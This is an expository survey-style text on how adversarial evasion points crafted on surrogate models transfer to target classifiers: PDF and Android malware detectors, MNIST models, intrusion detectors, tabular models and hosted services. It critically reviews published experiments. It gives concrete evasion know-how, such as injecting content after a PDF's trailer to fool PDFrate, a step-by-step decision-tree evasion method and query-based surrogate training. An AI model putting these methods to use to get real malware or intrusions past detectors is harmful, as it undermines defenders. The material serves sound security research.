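Each result for the RBF SVMs is a percentage of 800 test images. In 7.1% to 11.1% of cases, the target misclassified the image before the surrogate did. This would make no difference to an attacker who submitted each image only when it first fooled the surrogate, but it shows that the target's boundary is sometimes closer than the surrogate's.

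The last row is for a different type of model, a small network whose units respond to distance from stored points, much as the RBF kernel does. This similarity probably helps explain why the rates hardly changed. One of the five surrogates had also trained on the same images as this network.

The same ratio attack succeeded every time when the attacker had full access to an RBF SVM, so having only a surrogate lowered the success rate by about 30 percentage points. The drop in the PDF experiment was slight, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The PDF attacker could add up to 50 keywords and only had to cross one boundary in one direction, using features that clearly indicated legitimate files.

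Han and Rubinstein note that their results for linear SVMs are well above the roughly 40% that Papernot and colleagues found. The two experiments used different attack methods, which may explain some of the difference. Han and Rubinstein also limited the number of steps without reporting how far the final images were from the originals, so the two results cannot be compared at equal perturbation sizes. The target misclassifies about 5% of unaltered digits, so a few of the successes may be images it would have misclassified anyway.

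### What 1,000 PDF files can establish

The PDF experiment is good evidence that keeping a model's parameters secret does not always protect it. An attacker who knew the features and algorithm and had 100 files of the right kind did nearly as well as one who had the model itself.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much each piece of the attacker's knowledge helps. The targets classified almost every test file correctly, so their labels were nearly identical to the true labels, and the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from querying the target. The choice between the two sets of labels might matter for a target that makes many mistakes.

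The linear SVM was also so easy to evade that even a poor surrogate might have been enough. If adding /Linearized works in most cases, the attacker only needs a surrogate that ranks that keyword near the top, and 100 training files may be enough for that. In a task where the evidence is spread over thousands of features, a surrogate trained on so few examples could easily rank them wrongly.

The attacker's and defender's files came from the same set of 1,000, so the two samples were about as similar as separate samples can be. A real attacker would collect files at another time or from another source. The set was also small for measuring false positives. Each test half held about 250 legitimate files, so a 0.5% false positive rate amounts to about one file, and the threshold depended on one or two unusual documents in each split. Averaging over five splits only reduces this problem, since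 all five reuse the same files.

The PDF experiment also doesn't show whether an attack on feature counts still works once it is converted back into a working file. Biggio and colleagues altered the counts and argued that the corresponding changes to a PDF are easy to make, but they did not build the altered files. Šrndić and Laskov built such files in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* to attack PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware.

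PDFrate used 202 features, and its developers had publicly described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov found a way to set 35 of these freely and increase another 33. PDF readers jump from the end of a file to an index of its objects and ignore anything placed between the index and the end. PDFrate read the whole file, so text inserted there changed the features it measured without affecting what a PDF reader displayed.

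The features were too closely connected for the attacker to set each one independently. In one file, the attack required 918 occurrences of a keyword that marks the end of an object, but the finished file had 465. The attack also required a negative file size. Šrndić and Laskov made the changes they could and hoped the result would be close enough.

Researchers altered 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training and had scored at almost 100%. Knowing only the features, they lowered the median score to about 33%. When they also knew the original training data and the type of classifier, they lowered it to about 28%. They got the second result by copying feature values from a legitimate file, a simpler attack than the 2013 one. An independent analysis service confirmed that the malicious code still worked in every altered file.

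PDFrate's classifier was a random forest, which has no gradient to descend, so Šrndić and Laskov had to train a different type of model as the surrogate to use the 2013 attack against it.

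## Do evasion points carry over between different learning techniques?

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested how often evasion points cross between techniques, which a single attack like the one on PDFrate doesn't show. They used MNIST digits and five techniques: deep neural networks, logistic regression, linear SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training and gives each input the label of the most similar stored example.

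### Two experiments on handwritten digits

The first experiment measured transfer within each technique. Papernot and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and used each technique to train one model on each set, which gave 25 models. They altered the 10,000 test images against every model, then tested the altered images on the other four models trained with the same technique. They adjusted the size of the changes until the attacked model misclassified almost every image.

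The second experiment measured transfer between techniques, using one model per technique, each trained on all 50,000 images. It also included an ensemble that outputs the most common label among the five models' predictions. This time the aim was to make the changes about the same size for every technique, regardless of how well they fooled the surrogate.

| Points made on | Target | Share the target misclassified |
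|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression, different images | above 94% |
| Deep network | Deep network, different images | at least 49% |
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Ensemble | 44.14% |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Each of the five in turn | Deep network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

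The rates are computed over all the altered images, including any that failed to fool the surrogate. They also count images the target would have misclassified without an attack, usually about 8% for logistic regression on MNIST. The ranges in the last two rows include points made on the target itself, so the top of each range may not be a transfer result.

Nearest neighbours and the deep network both resisted evasion points crafted on models trained with other techniques. Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the deep network against every target except the deep network itself. An attacker who doesn't know the target's technique might therefore do well to start with logistic regression, the simpler model. Papernot and colleagues later used it as a surrogate in attacks on commercial services.

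### How to attack each technique

For the deep network and logistic regression, they used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Each pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. For logistic regression with two classes, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit raises the loss more. For a neural network, this only approximates the worst-case change, because the gradient changes as the pixels change.

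The digit SVM consists of ten linear SVMs, each of which separates one digit from the rest. To attack an image of digit k, they moved it directly against that digit's weights:

x* = x − ε · w_k / ‖w_k‖

Like the plain descent that Han and Rubinstein later improved with their ratio, this takes no account of the other nine digits' scores.

The nearest-neighbour classifier's label jumps when the stored example closest to the input x changes, so the classifier has no useful gradient. It was replaced with a smooth version that averages the labels of all the stored examples, weighting each example z in proportion to exp(−‖z − x‖²). The fast gradient sign method was applied to this version, and the resulting points were submitted to the original classifier.

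The decision tree required a new method, which uses the tree's structure:

1. Find the leaf that the input reaches, which gives its current label.
2. Go up to the test just above that leaf and search the other side for a leaf with a different label.
3. If there is none, go up another level and search again.
4. Change the features tested on the way to the new leaf so that the input ends up there.

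Suppose a decision tree for PDF files first tests whether a file has more than one script, and labels it legitimate if it doesn't. Otherwise, the tree tests whether the file has more than three fonts, and labels it legitimate if it does and malicious if it doesn't. An attacker can make a malicious file with three scripts and one font evade this tree by adding three fonts, without changing the number of scripts.

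In practice the method alters very few features, although it doesn't explicitly minimize the change. In the example, a linear detector that gives fonts a small weight would still classify the file as malicious.

### Unequal perturbations

Points made on the tree had an average ℓ1 change of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the deep network, logistic regression and the SVM. The tree attack has no setting that controls the size of the change, so Papernot and colleagues couldn't match it to the others. The tree's row in the matrix is therefore weak evidence about whether trees make good surrogates, since points made on any technique would probably transfer badly with a tenth of the perturbation. The 0.82% at the bottom of the deep network's range probably comes from this row, because a good network gets about that share of ordinary MNIST digits wrong.

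The comparison within techniques has a similar problem. In the first experiment, ε was 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method, where it measures the change per pixel, and 1.5 for the SVM attack, where it measures the ℓ2 length of the whole change. In the second experiment, ε values of 0.25 and 5, respectively, gave the same average ℓ1 change of 11.5%. If the change is proportional to ε, the logistic regression points in the first experiment changed by roughly 14% and the SVM points by only about 3.5%.

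SVM points transferred less well to other SVMs than logistic regression points did to other logistic regressions. Papernot and colleagues suggest this could be because SVMs are trained to find a wide margin between classes. The smaller changes used to make the SVM points are at least as plausible an explanation, especially since Han and Rubinstein got higher transfer rates between linear SVMs when they pushed images further past the surrogate's boundary.

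Papernot and colleagues also conclude that evasion points transfer better between models of the same technique when the models are differentiable. They count deep networks and logistic regression as differentiable, and SVMs as non-differentiable. But a linear SVM's score has a gradient, and their attack follows it. The SVM's label jumps at the boundary, but so does logistic regression's. Without the SVM, the evidence on non-differentiable models comes only from trees and nearest neighbours, and the tree attack made much smaller changes to the inputs.

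The finding that decision trees are the most vulnerable targets is better supported, because it holds across surrogates. However, the experiment did not include random changes of the same size as a control, and shifting every pixel by 0.25 could send many images down the wrong branch of a tree whichever direction the pixels moved.

The ensemble's 44.14% is lower than the other results might suggest. Three of its five voters, logistic regression, the SVM and the tree, were each wrong on most of the points made on logistic regression. But the deep network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were usually right, so the other three had to agree on the same wrong digit to outvote them, which they evidently did fairly often. The attacker also had an unusual advantage because the surrogate was one of the voters.

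### Credit, phishing and hospital records

Many security and finance systems work on tables of measurements, where tree-based models are still common. XGBoost, a popular example, uses boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured transfer among nine models on credit applications, phishing URLs and hospital records. The models were a random forest, XGBoost, five neural networks designed for tables and two tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on synthetic tables. It classifies new records by comparing them with labelled examples that the user supplies.

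Their attack first follows the gradient, if the model has one, and then runs an evolutionary search that needs only the model's output, so it can attack trees directly. They report how many positive-class records the target still classified correctly, averaged over five runs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. RLN, VIME and STG are three of the neural networks.

| Points made on | Credit, random forest | Credit, XGBoost | Phishing, random forest | Phishing, XGBoost |
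|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% | 76.3% | 57.0% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 80.5% | 72.9% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Random forest | 27.5% (direct) | 42.1% | 48.3% (direct) | 63.0% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% (direct) | 78.8% | 16.3% (direct) |

On the credit data, evasion points crafted against VIME worked better on the random forest than a direct attack, which had no gradient and relied on search alone. Against XGBoost, the VIME points did as well as the direct attack. A target without a gradient can therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can train a network on similar data. This didn't hold on the phishing data, where attacks through the same two networks did much less damage to the forest.

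Points made on the trees transferred less well. On the credit data, VIME's accuracy fell only from 67.1% without an attack to 53.4% on points from the forest and 50.7% on points from XGBoost. As in the MNIST study, trees may look like poor surrogates partly because the attacks on them are weaker.

Neural-network surrogates can differ greatly in how well their points transfer. On the hospital data, the forest's accuracy fell from 49.3% to 11.9% on points from the network TabNet, but only to 46.9% on points from another network, RLN. On the credit data, a third network, STG, was a poor surrogate for every other model and was also hard to fool with points from any of them.

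Another study of financial data, *Foe for Fraud* (2025), reports a transfer success rate of 94% from logistic regression to a random forest that had detected credit card fraud almost perfectly. This is close to the 87.42% from logistic regression to the decision tree on MNIST, but it comes from a single pair of models.

### Network traffic and malware

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used one neural network to make evasion points, then tested them on that network and 14 other intrusion detectors. The data were summaries of network connections from several public collections. Alatawi used eight attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method. The study measured the share of malicious records that each detector caught, first on ordinary test data and then with the altered records added.

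| Detector | Malicious records caught, ordinary data | With altered records added |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as surrogate | 92% | 57% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% |
| Decision tree | 97% | 69% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% |
| LightGBM, also boosted trees | 98% | 87% |
| Second neural network | 91% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 78% | 67% |

Just under half of the malicious records in the second test were altered, so these drops would be larger if measured on the altered records alone. On average across all 15 detectors, 41% of altered records passed as normal traffic.

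*Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) argues that transfer works best between models with similar architectures and is less likely between, for example, a neural network and a decision tree. Alatawi found the opposite. The second neural network's detection rate fell by 11 percentage points, compared with 28 for the decision tree and 32 for the random forest. The two boosted-tree detectors also differed, with XGBoost falling by 23 points and LightGBM by 11, so model type alone is a poor predictor of transfer.

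*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) used XGBoost, a neural network and logistic regression as surrogates to attack language models that classify network traffic, and found that the type of surrogate made little difference on average. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks through logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average and attacks through XGBoost 50.1%. The gap was larger on some datasets. On one, the rates were 34.3% for logistic regression and 28.7% for XGBoost, and on another they were 56.6% and 47.9%.

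In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network as a surrogate to attack a 200-tree random forest that detects malware. They trained both on 9,693 files from EMBER2018, a public malware dataset, using 30 features per file, but gave the network the forest's labels instead of the true ones. The network reached 74% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the forest.

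The fast gradient sign method raised the forest's error rate on the 1,195 test files from about 11.8% to as much as 52.9%. At the smallest budget, the error rate rose only to 18.9%.

Projected gradient descent, which repeats the same kind of step ten times and keeps the result within the budget, reached only 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues attribute this to the repeated steps fitting the surrogate too closely. Some of the difference comes from size, because the repeated steps produced changes about 21% smaller in ℓ2 than the single step did. At ε = 0.10, the single step's lead shrinks from 9 points to about 3.5 when both methods' changes have the same ℓ2 size. At ε = 0.20, the lead is still about 8 points after the same adjustment, so size can't be the whole explanation.

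### Transfer or fragility?

A target can also fail on points that barely affect the surrogate. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a convolutional network as the surrogate to attack a random forest, with 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. At a budget of ε = 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27%, while the convolutional network was still 95.5% accurate under attack.

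Most of the points that fooled the forest therefore can't have fooled the surrogate. Almost none of the forest's errors would qualify as transfer under the stricter count, which includes only points that succeed on the surrogate. The errors would still be useful to an attacker, but they may reflect the forest's general sensitivity to small changes more than any weakness it shares with the network.

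Comparing an attack with random noise can help show how much of its success comes from the surrogate. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared surrogate attacks on intrusion detectors with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. At ε = 0.5, the attack fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time and noise fooled it 26.1% of the time. The surrogate therefore added a lot, but without the noise comparison, all 64.7% would have been attributed to it. Against TabICL, one of the tabular foundation models, noise did nearly as well as the attack at larger values of ε.

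This comparison matters more for tables than for images, because table features often have very different meanings, and a small change to one can produce a record unlike any in the training data. None of the high transfer rates to random forests above comes with such a comparison, so these rates are better evidence that forests are easy to fool than that forests share weaknesses with the surrogates.

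### Could the altered records exist?

Like the 2013 PDF experiment, most of these attacks changed only the feature values. Alevcan and colleagues altered all 30 features of each program after rescaling them. Some are yes-or-no flags, such as whether a program has a digital signature, which can't change by a fraction in a real program. The researchers didn't rebuild the programs, so their results don't show that working malware could have the altered features.

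Raj and colleagues included the time of each connection and an arbitrary number that identifies it among the features in their experiment. A detector that relies on these may be learning when the researchers recorded each attack, and changing them slightly doesn't correspond to a new way of attacking a device. Alatawi and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* state that their results concern the models' features and don't establish that an attacker could produce the corresponding traffic.

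Djilani and colleagues also required altered records to obey rules about how the features relate to one another, with 9 rules for the credit data, 14 for the phishing data and 31 for the hospital data. The attack repairs any record that breaks a rule. This prevents impossible combinations of values, but a consistent row in a table still isn't a working phishing page or a loan application that a bank would accept.

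Attackers can also transfer a method of evasion instead of individual points. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained a policy, a learned rule for choosing successive changes to malware, against a surrogate detector. When the target differed from the surrogate in its training period, type of classifier and features, malware that had already evaded the surrogate evaded the target 41.4% of the time. Running the policy directly against the target raised the rate to 73.0%, but this attack queries the target, which gives the attacker more information than in the first case.

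North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, tested policies with real network probes. The attacker scanned a small computer to find its open network ports while a detector on that computer classified each probe. Policies learned against XGBoost evaded a convolutional network almost every time. In the other direction, the success rate was about two thirds, and a policy learned against a different neural network almost never evaded XGBoost. Each result comes from a single training run. The policy learned against XGBoost with no view of the features was also largely the same sequence of actions as the one learned against the convolutional network, so its success against that network is weak evidence of transfer.

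These probes were real traffic, but not all of them were useful. North and colleagues checked the replies and found that one type of probe got the same reply from open and closed ports. The policies often favoured this type because it evaded detection, but an attacker who used it would learn nothing about the computer.

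## How closely must the surrogate match the target?

To build a surrogate, an attacker needs training data, labels for that data, a set of features to measure and a learning algorithm. Most experiments so far have changed several of these at once, so they can't show how much each one matters.

### Starting from 100 examples

The attackers in the PDF experiment needed only 100 files, but those files came from the same collection as the target's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how an attacker with about that many examples can make more and have the target label them. The attacker sees only the target's labels, not its scores, and proceeds as follows:

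1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit, and ask the target to label it.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled set.
3. For each example, find the direction of change in each feature that raises the surrogate's score for the label the target gave. Make a new example by moving every feature by a fixed step λ in its direction.
4. Ask the target to label the new examples, add them to the set and train the surrogate again from scratch.
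5. Repeat the last two steps.

If S is the current set, O(x) the target's label for x and f the surrogate's scores, each round produces

S_new = S ∪ {x + λ · sign(∇f_O(x)(x)) : x in S}

The surrogate's training set doubles every round, so an attacker who starts with 100 examples has made 100 × 2³ = 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. Papernot and colleagues let the set double three times and then added only 400 new examples per round, so ten rounds take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries.

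The steps follow the surrogate's gradient because the surrogate's output changes quickly in those directions, and the attacker needs more labels there to learn where the target's output changes. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues chose new points with random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

In the earlier example of two-feature PDF detectors, scripts raise a file's score and comments lower it in both the surrogate and the target. Both models classify a file with three scripts and one comment as malicious. With λ = 1, the procedure adds a script and removes the comment. Both models also classify the new file as malicious, so the attacker learns little from the query. A step in the opposite direction gives a file with two scripts and two comments, which scores −0.1 on the surrogate and 0.2 on the target. The surrogate wrongly classifies this file as benign, and retraining it with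 the target's label can correct the mistake.

This may partly explain why surrogates usually matched their targets better when Papernot and colleagues reversed the step direction every three rounds. The explanation in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside their valid range.

### How well the surrogates copied their targets

Papernot and colleagues measured label agreement, the share of the 10,000 MNIST test images to which the surrogate and the target gave the same label. They had trained the targets on 50,000 images, while the surrogates started with 100 images, with new examples added over nine rounds.

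| Surrogate | Target: network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic procedure | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
| Network, alternating steps | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Network, alternating steps and fewer queries | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression, basic procedure | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
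| Logistic regression, alternating steps | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Logistic regression, alternating steps and fewer queries | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

A network could copy another network fairly well, but it matched only 48.62% to 62.75% of the decision tree's labels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's abrupt jumps make it hard to imitate.

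SVM surrogates did worst. They matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels, but only about 12% of the labels from a network or from logistic regression. Random guessing among ten digits would match about 10%. These low figures are probably due more to how the procedure generated examples for SVMs than to a limit of SVMs themselves. A linear SVM trained on ordinary labelled digits gets roughly nine in ten right, and two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of images.

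By the same arithmetic, an attacker with thousands of correctly labelled digits could match an accurate target 89.28% of the time without querying it, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. The procedure's advantage is that it needs only 100 images to start.

### Attacks on hosted models

Papernot, Jha and colleagues first tested the procedure on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and MetaMind trained a network with 94.97% accuracy that they could query but not inspect. They then trained one surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad.

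After six rounds, the first surrogate was 81.20% accurate and the second, which started from homemade data, was 67.00% accurate. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 to alter the 10,000 test images against each surrogate. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the images made on the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made on the second. Starting from homemade data therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points but transfer by only 5.5 points.

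Papernot and colleagues did the same with machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, again at ε = 0.3. The table gives the share of the 10,000 altered images that each service's model misclassified. The 2,000-query attacks used alternating steps and the cap on new examples.

| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
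| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

These results show that an attacker can fool a hosted model without knowing its type, parameters or training set. They don't show that 800 queries would defeat a fraud detector or a malware scanner, because the researchers had commissioned both models and tested them only on recognising digits from a standard public collection. Both models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and those errors count towards the rates.

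Amazon later stated in its documentation that its service used logistic regression. The 96.19% figure is therefore for transfer from one logistic regression model to another, which had already exceeded 94% in the researchers' own experiments. Google had not disclosed its method.

The target and the perturbation budget (ε) matter at least as much as the number of queries. When Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a convolutional network of their own through a surrogate with the same architecture, 22.35% of the altered images fooled it at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% did at ε = 0.5.

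### Agreement is not transfer

A surrogate that matches the target more closely doesn't always produce more effective attacks. With 800 queries, attacks made with a logistic regression surrogate fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time, compared with 87.44% for a neural network surrogate. But when Papernot and colleagues measured label agreement with their own logistic regression model, the neural network surrogate scored higher under every version of the training procedure.

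This comparison is suggestive but not exact, because the agreement figures come from a local model after nine rounds, whereas the 800-query attack on Amazon used three. Logistic regression learns faster, so it might have been the better copy after three rounds. By 6,400 queries both surrogates fooled Amazon's model more than 96% of the time, so a better copy could have improved on this only slightly.

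Two invented examples show that a surrogate's agreement with the target does not always predict whether attacks transfer. Suppose every legitimate PDF in a collection has both a title and an author, and no malicious one has either. A target that checks only the author and a surrogate that checks only the title agree on every file. But adding a title to a malicious file fools only the surrogate, so none of the attacks transfer. Now suppose a surrogate has the target's exact weights but the wrong threshold, so it calls every file malicious. It disagrees with the target on every legitimate file, yet it ranks the features in the same order as the target, so an attacker who uses that ranking and changes enough features will evade the target.

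An attacker can fix the first problem with queries. If the attacker queries the target with a file that has a title but no author, the target's label shows that the title doesn't matter. Ordinary files would never show this, so labels for artificial examples can be more useful than labels for real ones.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues concluded that there was "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate. They based this on three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier. One was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for the other two, but its evasion points transferred about as well or better.

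Their own results on digits suggest the opposite. They trained nine network designs as surrogates for the same target and attacked it at ε = 0.4. The three least accurate surrogates (69% to 71%) had transfer rates of 43% to 54%, while the most accurate (82.81%) had a rate of 75.74%. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88, or 0.81 without the design that duplicated the target's. Nine networks on one task can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that accuracy helps transfer when the surrogates are otherwise similar.

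Researchers can report surrogate-target agreement and attack success separately to avoid confusing them. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* trains its surrogate network on the target's probabilities, which carry more information than labels, and measures agreement on unaltered records separately from attack success.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separately tested the four parts of their FAIL framework. The framework describes an attacker by the features they know, the algorithm they use, the training instances they have and their leverage (the features they can change). Leverage differs from knowledge. For example, a spammer may know that a filter checks the age of a web domain but be unable to make the domain older.

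The attacked model was a convolutional network with 98.95% accuracy on MNIST. The attack, JSMA, changes a small number of pixels to make the model output a particular wrong label. Each setting had 100 attempts, and both columns below show shares of all attempts.

| What the attacker had | Fooled the attacker's model | Fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 80% | 80% |
| 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
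| 80% of the training images, plus new ones to make 50,000 | 96% | 19% |
| Half as many neurons in the fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
| One hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| No knowledge of 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| No knowledge of 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |

Success on the surrogate was a poor predictor of success on the target. Removing a layer, for example, made the surrogate very easy to fool, but only a tenth of the attacks worked on the target.

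Suciu and colleagues argue that these results contradict Papernot and colleagues' claim that the surrogate's architecture matters little, but the evidence for this is mixed. The surrogate with fewer neurons did as well as those with the target's architecture but different data, and only the shallower one did worse. The large drop is between using the target itself and using any surrogate. The experiment doesn't include a surrogate with the same architecture and data, trained afresh, so it can't show how much of that drop comes from retraining alone.

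Other studies suggest that retraining alone can make attacks less successful. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Gmail's file-type model lost more than half of their success rate when they relied on a copy with the same architecture. *NetGuise* (2026), which disguises network traffic to get it past censors' classifiers, reports a smaller gap of 5.8% to 14.4% between attacking the surrogate and attacking independently trained models of the same design.

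*TransferBreaker* (2026) tested a speech recognition surrogate that was trained on the target's data and differed from the target only in its random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. It concludes that two such models can share some weaknesses but not others. The target had a defence designed to reduce transfer, so ordinary models may diverge less.

The type of attack probably explains much of the gap between the 10% to 20% here and the 84% or more on hosted models. The original JSMA stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wanted label, so it has the weakness of any minimum-distance attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues modified it to keep changing pixels, and its average transfer rate rose from 14.70% with 7.14% of the pixels changed to 55.53% with 28.57% changed. They also counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier than getting a particular one. Suciu and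 colleagues offer another explanation, that the query procedure had given Papernot and colleagues a closer copy of the target.

The surrogate's design can also matter when the attacker never queries the target. *NetGuise* compared two surrogates, FastFlow and the larger UniNet, in attacks on other classifiers. Against the classifier GGFAST on one dataset, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time when trained on UniNet and 72.6% when trained on FastFlow.

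### Features the attacker doesn't know

In the FAIL experiment, attacks succeeded least often when the surrogate lacked some of the target's features. Suciu and colleagues cropped the border around each digit, so the surrogate learned only from the middle of the image, while the target received the whole image with its border unchanged. Only 3% and 7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18% and 19% for surrogates that used every pixel but had different data. With 100 attempts per setting, the difference between 3% and 7% is too small to mean much.

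The attacks failed because the surrogate had learned to recognise digits without the border, and so misjudged how the target would weigh the rest of the image. The attacker's inability to change the border doesn't explain the failures. An attacker who didn't know 32% of the pixels could still alter the other 68%. In another test, an attacker who knew everything about the target but could alter only 62% of each image succeeded 80% of the time.

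Suciu and colleagues found something similar in a poisoning attack on Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 features. When their surrogate used only 20% or 60% of the features, at most 12% of the attacks worked, compared with 50% when the attacker knew everything. Because these were poisoning attacks, the result is only indirect evidence about evasion. They suggest that keeping features secret is a promising defence, and some commercial malware detectors already do this.

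The PDFrate attack is a reason for caution, since it worked even though the developers had publicly described only some of the features. Few other studies test whether attacks transfer when the surrogate lacks some of the target's features. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports that the surrogates in the earlier malware attacks it reviews used the same features as the target and differed only in having less training data or a different architecture.

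Systematic schemes for testing mismatches can leave out differences in features. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) defines eight cases, according to whether the attacker and defender have the same data source, model architecture and balance of classes in their training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of these cases to deepfake detectors.

*REPLICANT* tests the effect of different features in attacks on Android malware detectors. The surrogate and target always had different training data. Malware that evaded the surrogate also evaded the target 44.7% of the time when the target was a different type of classifier, and 42.5% of the time when it used different features. Different features were therefore hardly more of an obstacle than a different type of classifier.

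These feature sets overlapped a great deal. One was a subset of Drebin's features, and another extended Drebin's by grouping functions that do similar things. The attack also modified the programs themselves by adding code from legitimate apps, which can change features the attacker doesn't know about. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the hidden pixels always kept their original values. Secret features are likely to protect a detector best when the attacker's changes can't affect them. For example, adding code would not change a reputation score that the vendor keeps for each program's publisher.

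## Which properties of the two models decide whether an attack transfers?

A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target are imperfect predictors of transfer, because neither measures which changes to an input would most increase the target's loss. Demontis and colleagues derived a more direct measure from the two models' input gradients. Their derivation applies to gradient-based attacks, so it does not cover decision trees or random forests.

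### The target's loss under a transferred attack

Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on an input x and ℓ̂(x) the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues use the loss −y·g(x), where y is the true label and g the discriminant function. For a malicious file, with y = +1, raising the loss by 1 therefore means lowering the score by 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. Measure the attack's success by the target's loss on the altered input, ℓ(x + δ̂), where δ̂ is the change that the attacker chose using the surrogate.
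2. Approximate that loss to first order, by multiplying each feature's change by the rate at which the loss changes with that feature: ℓ(x + δ̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ̂ · ∇ℓ(x).
3. Find δ̂. The attacker wants the change within the budget ε that raises the surrogate's loss the most. Under the same approximation and the ℓ2 norm, this is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient: δ̂ = ε∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖₂.
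4. Substitute this δ̂ into the second step. The target's loss then rises by

Δℓ = ε · (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖₂ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Since a cosine is at most 1, the gain can't exceed ε‖∇ℓ‖₂, which is what an attacker with perfect knowledge gets. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

Only the third step changes for the other norms. The attacker allocates the perturbation budget as in the earlier example of a linear detector with two weights, but uses the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's.

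### One pair of models under three norms

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

| Norm | Change chosen on the surrogate | Rise in the target's loss | Rise from a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 7 | 7 |

The surrogate ranks the two features in the wrong order, so the ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the wrong feature and gets only three quarters of the possible gain. The ℓ∞ attacker still gets the full gain because the surrogate has both signs right.

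A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean a different label. Suppose a linear target gives a malicious file a score of 4.9. Under ℓ2, a direct attack lowers the score to −0.1 and the file evades the target, but the transferred attack lowers it only to 0.1 and the target still catches the file. Under ℓ∞ both attacks succeed, and under ℓ1 both fail.

For a linear target, the formula also gives the extra budget that a surrogate attack needs. The file in the example is 4.9 / 5 = 0.98 from the target's boundary in ℓ2, but the transferred attack approaches that boundary at an angle, so it has to travel 0.98 / 0.96, or about 1.02. In general, the attacker needs the direct distance divided by the cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 doubles the budget and a cosine of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. This is another reason overshooting the surrogate's boundary helps.

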